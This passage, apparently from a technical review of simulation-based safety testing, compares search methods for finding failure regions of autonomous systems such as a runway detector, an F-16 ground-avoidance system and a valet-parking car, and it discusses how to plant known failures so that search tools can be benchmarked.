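Boundary refinement alone found more than nine times as many failures as exploration alone, but its probability estimate was almost useless. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement needs exploration to avoid concentrating on a single failure mode. An engineer who compared the two searches by the number of failures found would have chosen the one with the worse estimate.

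### Planted regions and a runway detector

The full comparison used 999 tests per search and three repeats. Besides Squares, it included a problem called Mixture, which fails where the Himmelblau function,

(x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)²,

is 15 or less. This function has four lowest points, but Mixture has only three failure regions, because two of the low points are joined by a pass at a height of about 13.3. A threshold of 13 would have made four regions.

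The average error in the failure probability was 0.7% on Squares and 0.1% on Mixture. The surrogate correctly predicted passes and failures for 100% of the input space on Squares and 99.84% on Mixture.

Moss and colleagues don't count the regions found, but the maps show that every search found all of them. The smallest Mixture region fills about 0.7% of the input space, so missing it in one of the three searches would have reduced the average agreement to about 99.77%. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, though, since the true miss rate could be as high as 63%.

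Finding the regions was also easy. A set of 999 uniformly random tests will hit all three Mixture regions more than 99% of the time. The adaptive rules mainly made the boundaries more accurate. On Squares, four methods that chose all their tests in advance had errors of 17% to 27%, but on Mixture a simple grid had an error of only 0.3%.

Moss and colleagues then used the method on a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's front camera. The flight simulator X-Plane produced the images. Each scenario had two parameters, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The assumed distribution centred the angle on 3 degrees and gave more weight to short distances, where a detection matters most. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

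The budget was again 999 runs, of which 571 failed, whereas random testing would have found about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and it settled after just over 400 runs. Moss and colleagues say the search found several disjoint failure modes.

They never measured recall on the detector, because they didn't know its true failure boundaries. The 571 failures can't substitute for recall, as the boundary-refinement result on Squares shows, and neither can the stable estimate. They also report how evenly the tests covered the input space, on a scale up to 1. The detector scored 0.68 and the planted problems scored between 0.64 and 0.66. This score isn't a good guide either, because a plain grid scored 0.77 on the planted problems but estimated the failure probability less accurately.

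Moss and colleagues designed a third planted problem, called Representative, to resemble the detector, matching its shape to the failure region they had observed there. It is therefore a reasonable test of how well the method traces that kind of boundary. It can't reveal a missed region, because it has only one region, and any region the search had overlooked in the detector would be absent from the copy too.

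Because there were only two parameters, a dense grid of simulator runs could have provided a reference set, an approach the next section covers. Moss and colleagues said in 2023 that the method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, so the question has practical importance.

### Searching for changes in behaviour

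In *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta (2017) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory generate scenarios at the transitions between a black-box system's "performance modes", its different ways of carrying out or failing a mission. They point out that an autonomous system can fail its mission even though every subsystem meets its requirements and reports no fault. This is especially likely when the system must choose between objectives it can't achieve together.

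In the landing example, such a search would look for pairs of nearly identical landings in which one aircraft stops on the strip and the other runs off the end. An engineer can learn more about the limits of safe operation from these pairs than from a collection of severe overruns.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation*, developed adaptive searches that aim to locate the boundaries between a system's performance modes with as few samples as possible. A clustering step then groups the scenarios by performance mode and ranks them by how well they reveal changes in the system's behaviour. After a software update, engineers could use this ranking to choose a small set of tests to rerun that are likely to show any difference.

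Clustering failures by performance mode is another way to count regions, and it is close to counting causes. Two failures could share a mode despite being far apart in the parameter space, or be neighbours and belong to different modes. However, clustering can't reveal a mode the search never reached, so a tester would need a separate list of the system's modes to measure recall.

### Part-X and the F-16

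When a falsification search finds no failure, an engineer can't tell whether the system is safe. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness with a method that aims to label the whole input space instead of stopping at one failure. The US military research agency DARPA funded the work, and one author was at Lockheed Martin.

Part-X divides the input space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the tests in each one. If the model predicts with high confidence that everything in a box passes, or that everything fails, Part-X labels the box accordingly. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along a randomly chosen input and tests both halves. It keeps running some tests in labelled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. The search ends when the test budget runs out, or when every box has a label or is too small to cut.

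Separate models should help with the problem AK-MCS had on the 25-region function, where a single surrogate underestimated the uncertainty in unexplored areas. Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits, under certain assumptions, on the total volume that Part-X mislabels. These limits don't guarantee that Part-X finds every failure region, because a small one can fit within the mislabeled volume they allow.

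Part-X was tested on three known functions. One of them, the Himmelblau function again, has a disconnected failure set, with a threshold of 40 and both inputs between −5 and 5. The same two low points share a failure region at this threshold, so there are again three regions. Part-X had 5,000 tests per search and 50 repeats.

The score was the total failing area. Part-X estimated it at 17.65 to 17.67, depending on the settings, while the paper's random-sampling reference was 17.03. Integrating the formula numerically gives 17.65, so Part-X was right and the reference was about 3.5% too low. (The paper gives two sizes for the reference sample. An error this large would be normal with 1,000 points but very unlikely with 150,000.)

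As with Mixture, this score implies that every search found every region. The three regions have areas of about 11.0, 3.9 and 2.8. If one of the 50 searches had missed the smallest region, the standard error of the average would have been about 0.055, but Pedrielli and colleagues report less than 0.0001. However, the regions were easy to find, since about 115 random tests would have had a 95% chance of hitting all three.

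The simulator was a simplified F-16 with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft out of a dive before it hits the ground. The scenario parameters were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and a failure was any flight that hit the ground within 15 seconds. Pedrielli and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the starting altitude. Each search again had 5,000 runs, and the table shows how many of the 50 searches found at least one failure.

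| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 and above | 0 | 0 |

Part-X was clearly better than random testing at finding a first failure when failures were rare. But this comparison tests falsification, and Pedrielli and colleagues did not measure recall of failure regions on the F-16.

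At 2,300 feet, Part-X's estimate of the total failing volume was about 1% higher than an estimate from 250,000 random runs. The random estimate had a 95% interval of roughly 19% either side, so the two could agree within that interval even if Part-X had missed a region holding a tenth of the failing volume.

Part-X gives the engineer some warning of what it may have missed. At 2,338.5 feet, where it found no failures, its estimate of the failing volume was still slightly above zero, with an interval that included zero. The engineer could see which boxes were still in doubt and run more tests there, but would get no such warning about a failure region inside a box that Part-X had wrongly labelled safe.

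Much of the field still concentrates on finding a first failure. In an annual competition for falsification tools, participants submit inputs that make a system violate a requirement, and an organizer checks that each failure is real. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight tools and notes that the usual techniques stop when they find a failing input. The benchmarks include the F-16 and five artificial systems generated to test such tools, so the competition already has much of what a paired comparison needs. But when a tool stops at its first failure, we can't tell whether it would have found a second failure region.

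One of the teams also reverse-engineered each benchmark to give its search extra guidance. For the F-16, the search favoured a high initial roll angle and a low initial pitch angle. An engineer who understands a system may reasonably do the same, but the result then depends partly on the engineer's knowledge and is weaker evidence of how the search would perform on an unfamiliar black box.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

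*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, comes closest to measuring recall on simulators. Its method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into new samples resembling its training data. Each sample is a sequence of disturbances, such as the sensor errors at every time step of a flight.

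DiFS first draws disturbances from the assumed distribution, runs the simulator and records each run's safety margin, which serves the same purpose as g. It usually sets a threshold at the median margin and trains the diffusion model on the disturbances whose margins are at or below it. The model then generates disturbances intended to have margins between the threshold and failure. DiFS runs these, lowers the threshold, retrains the model and repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

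Like subset simulation, DiFS ranks all its tests on one scale, so a decoy slope could presumably mislead it too. It may be less vulnerable than subset simulation because it keeps about half of each batch instead of a tenth and continues to train on earlier tests that still meet the threshold.

Its planted problem doesn't test this weakness. The system fails when |x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3, where both inputs are standard normal. This gives two regions that are mirror images, so neither can outrank the other. They are rare, though, and with DiFS's budget of 50,000 tests, random testing would have less than a 1% chance of hitting both. (The paper prints a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.)

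The main score was coverage, the share of reference failures with at least one generated sample nearby. Delecki and colleagues report coverage of 98% in the main comparison and 84% in a second one, but do not explain the difference. Each of the two regions holds half of the failures, so a search that missed one would score about 50% at most. Both averages are high enough, and the scores vary little enough, to imply that all five repeats found both regions.

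Delecki and colleagues used the same score on four simulators, each with 1,000 reference failures from random testing. In the lunar lander simulation, errors in the position and orientation readings can make the craft miss its landing pad. The F-16 simulation uses the same type of ground-avoidance system as the Part-X study, but disturbs six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps. The table compares DiFS with two older methods, each given 100,000 simulator runs per search.

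| Simulator | Method | Generated samples that failed | Reference failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | No failures to score |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures but covered almost none of the reference set. The low coverage isn't surprising, since the method trains an agent to find a single most likely failure, and it may do that well. If the study had reported only the share of samples that failed, adaptive stress testing would have appeared to be the best method.

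DiFS's 88% coverage on the lander is impressive given that failures occur less than once in a million random runs. Collecting the reference failures took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. However, coverage doesn't show whether the missing 12% were scattered among familiar kinds of failure or belonged to a separate region. The nearest-neighbour problem described earlier also applies to any region that supplies five or fewer of the 1,000 reference failures.

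Delecki and colleagues plotted disturbances in two dimensions to look for separate kinds of failure, and found two for the lander. They plotted DiFS's own samples, so the plot couldn't show a kind that DiFS had missed. Plotting the reference failures would have been a better check. They found no sign of separate kinds on the F-16, so the 98% coverage there may come from a problem with only one failure region.

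*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) later compared similar methods on simulated driving through a four-way intersection. For each scenario, it plots more than 1,000 samples from a diffusion model against failures from random testing. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two areas and too many in a third, which was relatively rare in the reference data. This was also the only scenario in which the diffusion model didn't have the higher failure rate, so here too the method with more failures represented the failure set less well.

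### The paired results

The table includes the planted problems with more than one region. Budgets are per search.

| Study | Planted regions | Planted budget and score | Simulator and budget | Simulator score | Recall on the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues | 2 (Squares) and 3 (Mixture) | 999 tests; probability errors of 0.7% and 0.1% | Runway detector; 999 runs | 571 failures; estimated probability 0.0058 | Never measured |
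| Pedrielli and colleagues | 3 (Himmelblau) | 5,000 tests; failing area correct to about 0.1% | F-16; 5,000 runs | At least one failure in 35 of 50 searches at 2,338 feet | Never measured |
| Delecki and colleagues | 2 (corners) | 50,000 tests; coverage 98% or 84% | Lunar lander and F-16; 100,000 runs | Coverage 88% and 98% | Share of reference failures, not of regions |

The two F-16 results aren't comparable, even though both studies adapted the same published flight model. Part-X searched over three initial angles with the aircraft starting at about 2,300 feet, while DiFS searched over 1,200 sensor errors with the aircraft starting at 600 feet. A failure region in one search space has no obvious counterpart in the other.

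The planted problems also have far fewer inputs than most of the simulators. They all have two, whereas the lunar lander has 400. The runway detector is the exception, with two parameters like the planted problems, but it has no recall score.

Failure regions are easiest to count in another of DiFS's simulators, a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. It can fall left or right, so there are two known failure modes even though each test has 100 parameters. DiFS covered more of the reference failures than the other two methods, which both scored below 50%. Delecki and colleagues plot the falls but don't report how many of the five searches found both directions. That number would give a complete-recovery rate on a simulator without requiring a reference set.

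## How can the failure regions of a simulator be known in advance?

Anyone can list the pendulum's failure modes without running the simulator, but few autonomous systems are that simple. For the others, a tester can either run the simulator at parameter values spaced closely enough to map where the system fails, or plant failures in the simulator and record where they are. Mapping shows the system's natural failures, but it requires too many runs when there are more than a handful of parameters. Planting works with any number of parameters, but the failures are artificial.

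### Mapping a parking system

Sorokin and colleagues mapped their valet-parking system by testing every combination of 25 values for each of its three parameters, which took 15,625 runs in the driving simulator Prescan. The failing runs became the reference set. A run failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. To get failing areas of different sizes, they set the distance and speed limits at three levels. The broad definition of failure produced 558 failing runs (3.6% of the grid), the medium one 90 (0.6%) and the strict one 62 (0.4%).

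The second system was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Each test was a distorted image of a 5, and the test counted as a failure if the network gave another digit a higher score than 5 by a wide enough margin. Failures were far more common than in the first system, covering 18% to 27% of the grid depending on how failure was defined.

They compared random testing with three guided searches. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best tests found so far. OMOPSO moves a swarm of tests through the parameter space, drawing them towards good results. The third, a diversified NSGA-II, also rewards tests that are far from earlier ones and replaces some of the worst tests with random ones.

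All three try to optimise several scores at once. For the parking system, the main two were the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest point. A fast near miss may be more severe than a slow collision on speed but less severe on distance, so there is no single worst test. The searches therefore look for *Pareto-optimal* tests, those for which no other test is at least as severe on every score and more severe on at least one.

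Each search had 2,000 runs on the parking system and was repeated 10 times. The table gives the average Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), where lower values mean better coverage.

| Failure definition | Random testing | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

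No guided search covered the failing inputs better than random testing on either system. Random testing was significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on the parking system under the strict definition. Diversification closed an average of 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing (60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits), but random testing was still significantly better in four of six comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive.

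NSGA-II found more failures than random testing. In one run under the broad definition, it found 429, compared with 89 for random testing, but its failures were bunched together. It also reached its first failure sooner on average, so it was the better method for falsification.

The number of distinct failures a search finds depends on how they are counted, as an earlier experiment on the parking system shows. In *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) added a statistical classifier to NSGA-II to predict where failures lie. After 1,000 runs, the guided search had found an average of 93 distinct failures, against 28 for random testing. But failures counted as distinct if they differed enough in distance or speed, which are outcomes of a test. This rule could merge failures with very different pedestrian start times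 or separate almost identical scenarios. The experiment also had no reference set, so its result doesn't show that the guided search covered more of the failing inputs.

### Why Pareto search leaves gaps

Sorokin and colleagues also give a geometric argument, which assumes that the search optimises several numerical scores and looks for Pareto-optimal tests. It also assumes that, on a plot with one axis per score, the failures fill an area with as many dimensions as there are scores. With two scores, they fill a patch of the plane and not just a line. Both systems meet these assumptions.

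The best achievable (Pareto-optimal) combinations of two scores form a line along the edge of that patch. The set of inputs that produce them also has fewer dimensions than the set of all failing inputs. In the parking system, the failing inputs fill a volume, and the Pareto-optimal ones form at most a surface inside it. A search that converges on that surface leaves most of the volume untested.

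This argument describes where a search ends up, but the experiments scored every failure found along the way, so it can't explain the measured gap by itself. It also depends on the number of scores, although they say it doesn't. Suppose a test has two inputs and three scores, which are its distances from three fixed points. Every test inside the triangle formed by those points is Pareto-optimal, so the optimal tests fill an area. This exception matters little for most simulators, which have more parameters than scores.

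A more serious problem for recall of regions is that a search for Pareto-optimal tests can work perfectly and still abandon a whole failure region. Suppose the parking system has two failure regions, and for every failure in one, some failure in the other has the car both closer and faster. The milder region then contains no Pareto-optimal tests, so the search will abandon it. Subset simulation loses a region in a similar way when it ranks all tests on one scale.

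Random testing's advantage probably wouldn't extend to rare failures. NSGA-II's average CID was 3.2 times that of random testing under the broad definition, 2.0 times under the medium and 1.6 times under the strict. If only one test in 10,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would have an 82% chance of finding no failures. A guided search would do better if its scores led it towards at least one region, though it could still miss the others.

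The chance that a random test hits a failure region depends only on the region's share of the parameter space. Adding parameters lowers that chance only if it shrinks the share, which it often does. If a failure requires each of three parameters to be in a particular fifth of its range, its region fills 0.8% of the space, and 2,000 random tests will almost certainly hit it. With six such parameters, the share is 0.0064%, and the chance that 2,000 tests hit the region drops to 12%. The finding that random testing covers failures best is therefore good evidence about systems with few parameters and fairly common failures, but it shouldn't be assumed to hold for other systems.

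### What a grid costs and what it misses

The parking system was quick to map. Sorokin and colleagues give two total times for the 15,625 runs, 43 hours and 86.8 hours, or about 10 and 20 seconds per run. The table uses 10 seconds per run and a coarser grid with 20 values per parameter.

| Parameters | Runs | One simulator | 1,000 simulators in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
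| 4 | 160,000 | 19 days | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 6 | 64 million | 20 years | 7 days |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 8,100 years | 8 years |

A well-funded programme could therefore run a grid over six parameters, but almost no one could run one over eight. Random runs are the alternative when there are many parameters, because the number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are. That number can also be very large, and Delecki and colleagues needed two billion runs for their lunar lander.

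Even a completed grid can miss a region narrower than its spacing. The parking study used 25 pedestrian start times, about 0.2 seconds apart. If the car fails only within a window 0.1 seconds wide, the grid has about an even chance of missing it. A box-shaped region half as wide as the spacing in each of the three parameters has a one-in-eight chance of containing a grid point. With six parameters, the chance is one in 64.

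Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify that their grid reached every separate region, but they give two reasons for thinking it fine enough. First, the CID scores stabilised as the grid became finer. Under the strict definition, random testing scored 0.382 on a 1,000-point grid, 0.259 on an 8,000-point grid and 0.272 on the full one. This shows that the large regions were well mapped, but a region narrow enough to be missed by all three grids wouldn't change any of the scores. Second, they argue that tiny parameter changes, such as a difference of less than 0.075 metres per second in the pedestrian's speed, are unlikely to affect the system. That is plausible for a car braking smoothly, but less so for software that switches between modes at a threshold.

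To measure recall of regions, a tester must also group the failing grid points into regions. The simplest rule joins failing points that are neighbours on the grid. This rule can split one region in two if the connection between the parts is thinner than the grid spacing, and it can break up a thin diagonal region. Running extra tests between neighbouring groups would settle many of these cases. CID doesn't require grouping the points, and Sorokin and colleagues don't report how many regions the parking system has.

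When the simulator is too slow to grid, one suggestion is to replace it with a surrogate model. A tester could then grid the surrogate and run the search on it too. The resulting map of failure regions would be as accurate as the grid allows, however poorly the surrogate matched the simulator, because the search would be scored on the surrogate's own failures. Using that map to score a search of the real simulator is risky. If the surrogate was fitted to runs that missed a failure region, the map will probably omit that region, and a search that also misses it will appear to have perfect recall.

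### A test space small enough to run completely

A grid has no gaps if each parameter can take only a few fixed values. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used such a space to measure recall exactly. They tested models that classify images, detect paraphrases and write code. They corrupted each model's inputs in four ways, each at six levels of severity (including none), and ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. For images, the corruptions were noise, blur, pixelation and changes in brightness.

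The known set in this study is a Pareto front, the configurations with the best trade-offs between reducing the model's performance and keeping the corrupted input close to the original. The front contains between 12 and 30 configurations, depending on the task and the measure of closeness. Recall is the share of these configurations that a search has tried.

That differs from recall of failure regions in three ways. There is no line between passing and failing, so a configuration can be on the front even if it does little damage. A configuration that ruins the model's performance is left out if another does slightly more damage while changing the input slightly less. Neighbouring configurations also count separately, so a search can raise its recall several times without finding a new kind of failure.

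TESTNAV, which uses NSGA-II, recovered the fronts after trying 36% to 89% of the configurations. A random order would need 92% to 97% on average, so TESTNAV needed fewer trials, though sometimes only slightly fewer. On the image task, however, its final recall averaged 0.993 over ten runs. The front had 27 configurations, so there were about two misses across all ten runs, and one or two runs were incomplete.

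Simpler searches that combined both goals into one score did well too. Arif and colleagues also measured how early each search found the front. TESTNAV was best in three of the eight comparisons, and a greedy search or an ordinary genetic algorithm was best in the other five.

These scores probably make TESTNAV look better than it is. Arif and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings on the same four benchmarks used for the comparison, and chose the combination with the best recall. They gave the genetic algorithm the same settings, but random search had nothing to tune. It would be fairer to choose the settings on some benchmarks and report recall on others.

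NSGA-II is designed to find a Pareto front, so it does well here, where the front is the target. It did poorly on the parking system because the goal there was to cover all the failures, most of which weren't on the front.

### Planted faults in a simulated car

Planting faults avoids the work of mapping the failure regions. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) put 20 faults, each with its own switch, into the control software of a simple simulated car. The car had to reach a target on a randomly generated road map without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing the centre line. One fault halved the range at which the car could see road markings. Another made the car look for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking.

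One study tested whether *situation coverage*, the share of possible kinds of situation that a set of tests includes, helps testers find faults. It defined 216 kinds of situation, based on distances such as that from the car's starting point to its target. The method guided by situation coverage generated 20,000 maps but ran only those that represented a new kind of situation, about 170 on average. These covered about 80% of the kinds. In the same computing time, random testing ran 218 maps and covered 36%.

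Both methods found every fault used in the experiment. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with the guided method and 4.50 with random testing. In another experiment, situation coverage was only weakly related to how often runs revealed a fault.

The test was too easy to distinguish the methods. Hawkins and Alexander used only seven of the 20 faults, chosen because they were easy to trigger. They needed easy faults because the car was unreliable, with accidents in about a third of runs even when no planted fault was switched on. They counted a planted fault as found if its code ran and the car had an accident, whatever the cause.

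Under this rule, even a harmless fault could count as found. If its code ran on every map, about a third of the maps would seem to reveal it, and it would almost certainly be counted as found at least once in 170 maps. The perfect recall of both methods is therefore almost meaningless. The averages are better evidence, because seven harmless faults would have produced at most about 2.3 apparent discoveries per map. But the guided method's maps had longer routes, which gave the car more time to have an unrelated accident, so some of the method's small advantage may come from such accidents.

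Hawkins and Alexander recommend using a more mature system and harder faults. They could also have corrected the scoring with the simulator they had, which can repeat a run exactly when given the same random seeds. A tester could run each map with the fault off and then on, and count the fault only if the accident happens with it on but not with it off. This could still miscount, because a fault that changes the car's route may lead it into an unrelated accident. Repeating the pair of runs with several seeds would show whether the fault makes accidents more likely.

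The study also ran each map once per fault, with the other six switched off. This made it easier to identify the cause of an accident, but the search never had more than one planted fault to find at a time. To learn whether an adaptive sampler will find one failure region and miss the rest, a tester has to switch on all the planted failures at once.

### How to plant failure regions

To create a known failure region, the tester has to tie a software fault to particular values of the scenario parameters. If the fault halved the car's vision everywhere, it could cause accidents in many unrelated situations, and nobody would know in advance where they all were.

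1. **Choose the trigger conditions.** The software could brake half a second late when the car's speed is between 2.0 and 2.4 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed is between 1.2 and 1.4, and the pedestrian sets off between 3.0 and 3.3 seconds into the test. These conditions cover 0.12% of the parameter space, and 2,000 random tests would have a 91% chance of meeting them at least once.
2. **Vary the size and position.** Halving all three ranges reduces the share to 0.015% and the random chance to 26%. A series of regions from large to small shows the size at which the search begins to miss them. Some should lie near the system's ordinary operating conditions and others near the edges of the space.
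3. **Hide the list.** One team plants the failures and another runs the search. The search team fixes its budget and settings beforehand, and doesn't know how many regions there are.
4. **Confirm that each region fails.** The planting team runs random tests inside each region, with the fault on and off. If 60 tests all fail with it on, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the region fails. If the same tests pass with it off, the planted fault is the cause.
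5. **Score the search.** The planting team matches each failure found to the trigger conditions it meets, then reruns it with that fault off. Repeating the search gives a complete-recovery rate, which the team can compare with the rate expected from random testing.

Confirmation matters because meeting the trigger conditions doesn't guarantee a failure. The car may be far enough from the pedestrian to stop in time even if it brakes late. The real failure region would then be smaller than planned, and the team that planted the fault would have to map the real region or make the fault more severe.

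The tester can also plant a failure in the scenario and leave the software unchanged. For example, a parked van could block the car's view of the pedestrian, but only for certain start times. This suits a system whose supplier won't allow changes to the code. But the tester has less control over whether the failure occurs, because a good system may cope with the blocked view.

How suddenly the fault appears can change which search does best. If the braking delay jumps from zero to half a second at the edge of the region, the results of nearby tests don't show that the region is close. If the delay grows gradually, the safety margin shrinks as tests approach the region, which can guide a search. A benchmark should include both kinds of fault, since using only sudden ones would underrate guided searches and using only gradual ones would overrate them.

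The shape of the regions can also introduce a bias. Ranges like those in the example form a box with sides parallel to the parameter axes. Sorokin points out that decision trees, another type of classifier used to guide searches, draw this kind of boundary. A search guided by decision trees would therefore have an advantage on box-shaped regions that it might lose on curved or slanted ones.

### Artificial faults and the system's own

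Planted faults may not resemble those developers make by accident. Hawkins and Alexander describe theirs as plausible but not necessarily representative of the range of likely faults, and they chose them partly because they were easy to write. A fault that depends on a long sequence of events is harder to plant and probably harder to find.

Reintroducing defects that developers have already found and fixed can make the set more realistic. These are real mistakes, but they are a biased sample because someone managed to find each one, and the defects that matter most here are those that existing methods miss. Experiments are needed to test whether recall of planted faults predicts recall of natural ones.

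The system's own unknown failures complicate the test further. If they are common, an adaptive sampler may use most of its simulations on them and miss the planted regions. A search of the unmodified system would have the same difficulty, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the benchmark. But it makes the score depend on which bugs the software has at the time, and a search might seem to improve only because developers had fixed a common one. Running the benchmark on a mature version of the software reduces the problem.

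Testers should leave natural failures out of the recall score and report them separately, because nobody knows how many there are. If a planted region overlaps a natural one, a search could hit the overlap without detecting the planted fault, so the planting team should move the planted region or exclude the overlap from scoring.

### US defence guidance

The US Defense Department states its requirements in instructions and manuals and uses guidebooks to show practitioners how to meet them, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres.

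Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on operational testing, requires "scientific rigor" and says that testing should draw on the latest methods. Its examples include combinatorial testing, which tries combinations of settings, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs. The passage that names these methods doesn't require testers to show that a search tool can find known failures.

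The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems comes closer to the kind of search discussed here. It has sections on automated outlier search and boundary testing, failure path testing, and the difficulty of judging whether tests are adequate. Its executive summary recommends adversarial testing and methods for validating models, but doesn't mention checking the search tool itself. A summary would rarely include such a specific requirement, so the omission is only weak evidence of what the department expects. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), supports earlier testing of systems that use AI.

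The manual does require something similar for data. Testers must keep an independent test dataset that has no examples in common with the model's development data, and they must not share it with the developers. The dataset should also grow over time. A hidden set of planted failures would apply the same principle to the search tool. Like the dataset, it would need to grow, because a search team that has seen the list can tune the tool to find those regions.

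## Does recall on planted problems predict recall on an autonomy simulator?

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether the share of planted failures a search tool finds predicts the share it will find on a test team's own simulator. A literature search up to October 2026, covering structural reliability, simulation-based testing and software testing, found no study that scored many methods on planted regions, scored the same methods on a simulator of an autonomous system, and compared the results. Software testers have argued over a similar question for years, though, and their evidence suggests that the answer depends on what the team wants to predict.

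### Number, ranking or gross defects

Random testing has the same expected recall on a planted problem and a simulator if the planted regions fill the same shares of the sampled space as the natural ones. Adaptive samplers have no such rule, so one that finds 90% of planted regions won't necessarily find about 90% of the simulator's regions. The diffusion-based method DiFS had broadly similar coverage on its planted problem and on two simulators, but that is only one method, and coverage of failures isn't the same as recall of regions.

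The ranking of methods might carry over to a simulator even if the recall values don't. This is plausible because, when there are several failure regions, a method that spreads its tests widely should beat one that refines the first boundary it meets, whether in a formula or a simulator. But Moran and Morato's learning functions ranked very differently on different formulas, so the ranking on any one formula is unlikely to predict the ranking on a simulator. An average over many formulas might predict it better.

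Planted problems may at least expose gross defects in a search method. Subset simulation usually loses the more important region of Breitung's decoy problem because it ranks all its tests on one scale, and it should do the same on any simulator whose safety margin has similar slopes. This kind of prediction has the best support because it rests on a known cause. But passing a planted problem doesn't predict success on a simulator, since the method may have a different weakness that the problem didn't trigger. A method that fails may still do well on a simulator that lacks the feature that caused the failure.

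### What could break the link

The planted problems in the paired studies had two inputs, and many simulators have far more. If 200 tests are spread evenly over two parameters, neighbouring tests are about 7% of a parameter's range apart. With ten parameters the gap is nearly 60% of the range, so a surrogate model has little data to support its predictions across most of the space. Even inputs that don't affect the outcome can change how well a search method performs, and they reduced the advantage of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching method.

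Most planted problems also give the same result every time, while a simulated drive may pass on one run and fail on the next. If the system fails in 30% of runs within a region, random testing needs about 3.3 times as many tests to see a first failure there as it would if every run failed. The increase could be larger for an adaptive sampler, because its first test in the region will probably pass, which may steer later tests away.

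Planted problems and simulators also differ in how much their output helps a search. A smooth planted function slopes towards its failures, but the output of a runway detector that reports only success or failure has no slope, and neither does that of software that switches abruptly to the wrong mode. A guided search then has little to guide it until it happens to hit the failure region. It may be no more likely to do so than random testing, which has a poor chance of hitting a very small region.

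Someone testing a real simulator also doesn't know how many failure regions it has, so they can't tell when to stop adjusting the budget, the number of clusters or the stopping rule. On a planted problem, a developer can keep adjusting these until the search finds every region.

Recall on planted regions may not predict recall on the simulator even when the regions have the same sizes and shapes, because an adaptive sampler responds to the values of g everywhere, including where the system is safe. Breitung's example of two functions with the same failure set shows how rewriting g could send a search to a different region. A copy of the parking system's failing area with g sloping smoothly toward it could therefore be much easier to search than the parking system itself.

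### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing, a software testing method, did well on simulated failures but later disappointed. It draws several random candidates and runs the one furthest from all earlier tests. The idea is that failing inputs tend to form connected regions, so evenly spread tests should hit one sooner. Earlier studies suggested that this could roughly double each test's chance of exposing a failure.

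Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that all the evidence on the method came from simulations or from programs that failed unreasonably often. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 *mutants*, copies of programs with small deliberate errors. One mutant of a program that classifies triangles failed on about one input in 66,000. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) reports that Arcuri and Briand found no significant difference in the number of tests that random testing and adaptive random testing needed on this mutant. But random testing took 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes because it spent nearly all its time calculating distances between tests.

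The objection about time mostly doesn't apply to autonomous systems. With ten candidates per step and failures this rare, even if adaptive random testing halves the number of tests, it saves time only if running a test takes at least about 165,000 times as long as calculating one distance. Arcuri and Briand considered such a ratio highly unlikely for ordinary software. But their timings imply that calculating a distance took a fraction of a microsecond, so the threshold is well under a tenth of a second per test. A run of the parking simulator took at least ten seconds.

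The objection about failure rates does apply. With 50 tests, random testing has about a 0.08% chance of exposing the triangle fault, and a method that doubled that chance would still almost always miss it. In a planted problem where a tenth of the space fails, 50 random tests would nearly always find a failure, so the benchmark would make an inadequate test budget look adequate. The planted regions should therefore be about as rare as the failures the engineer is worried about.

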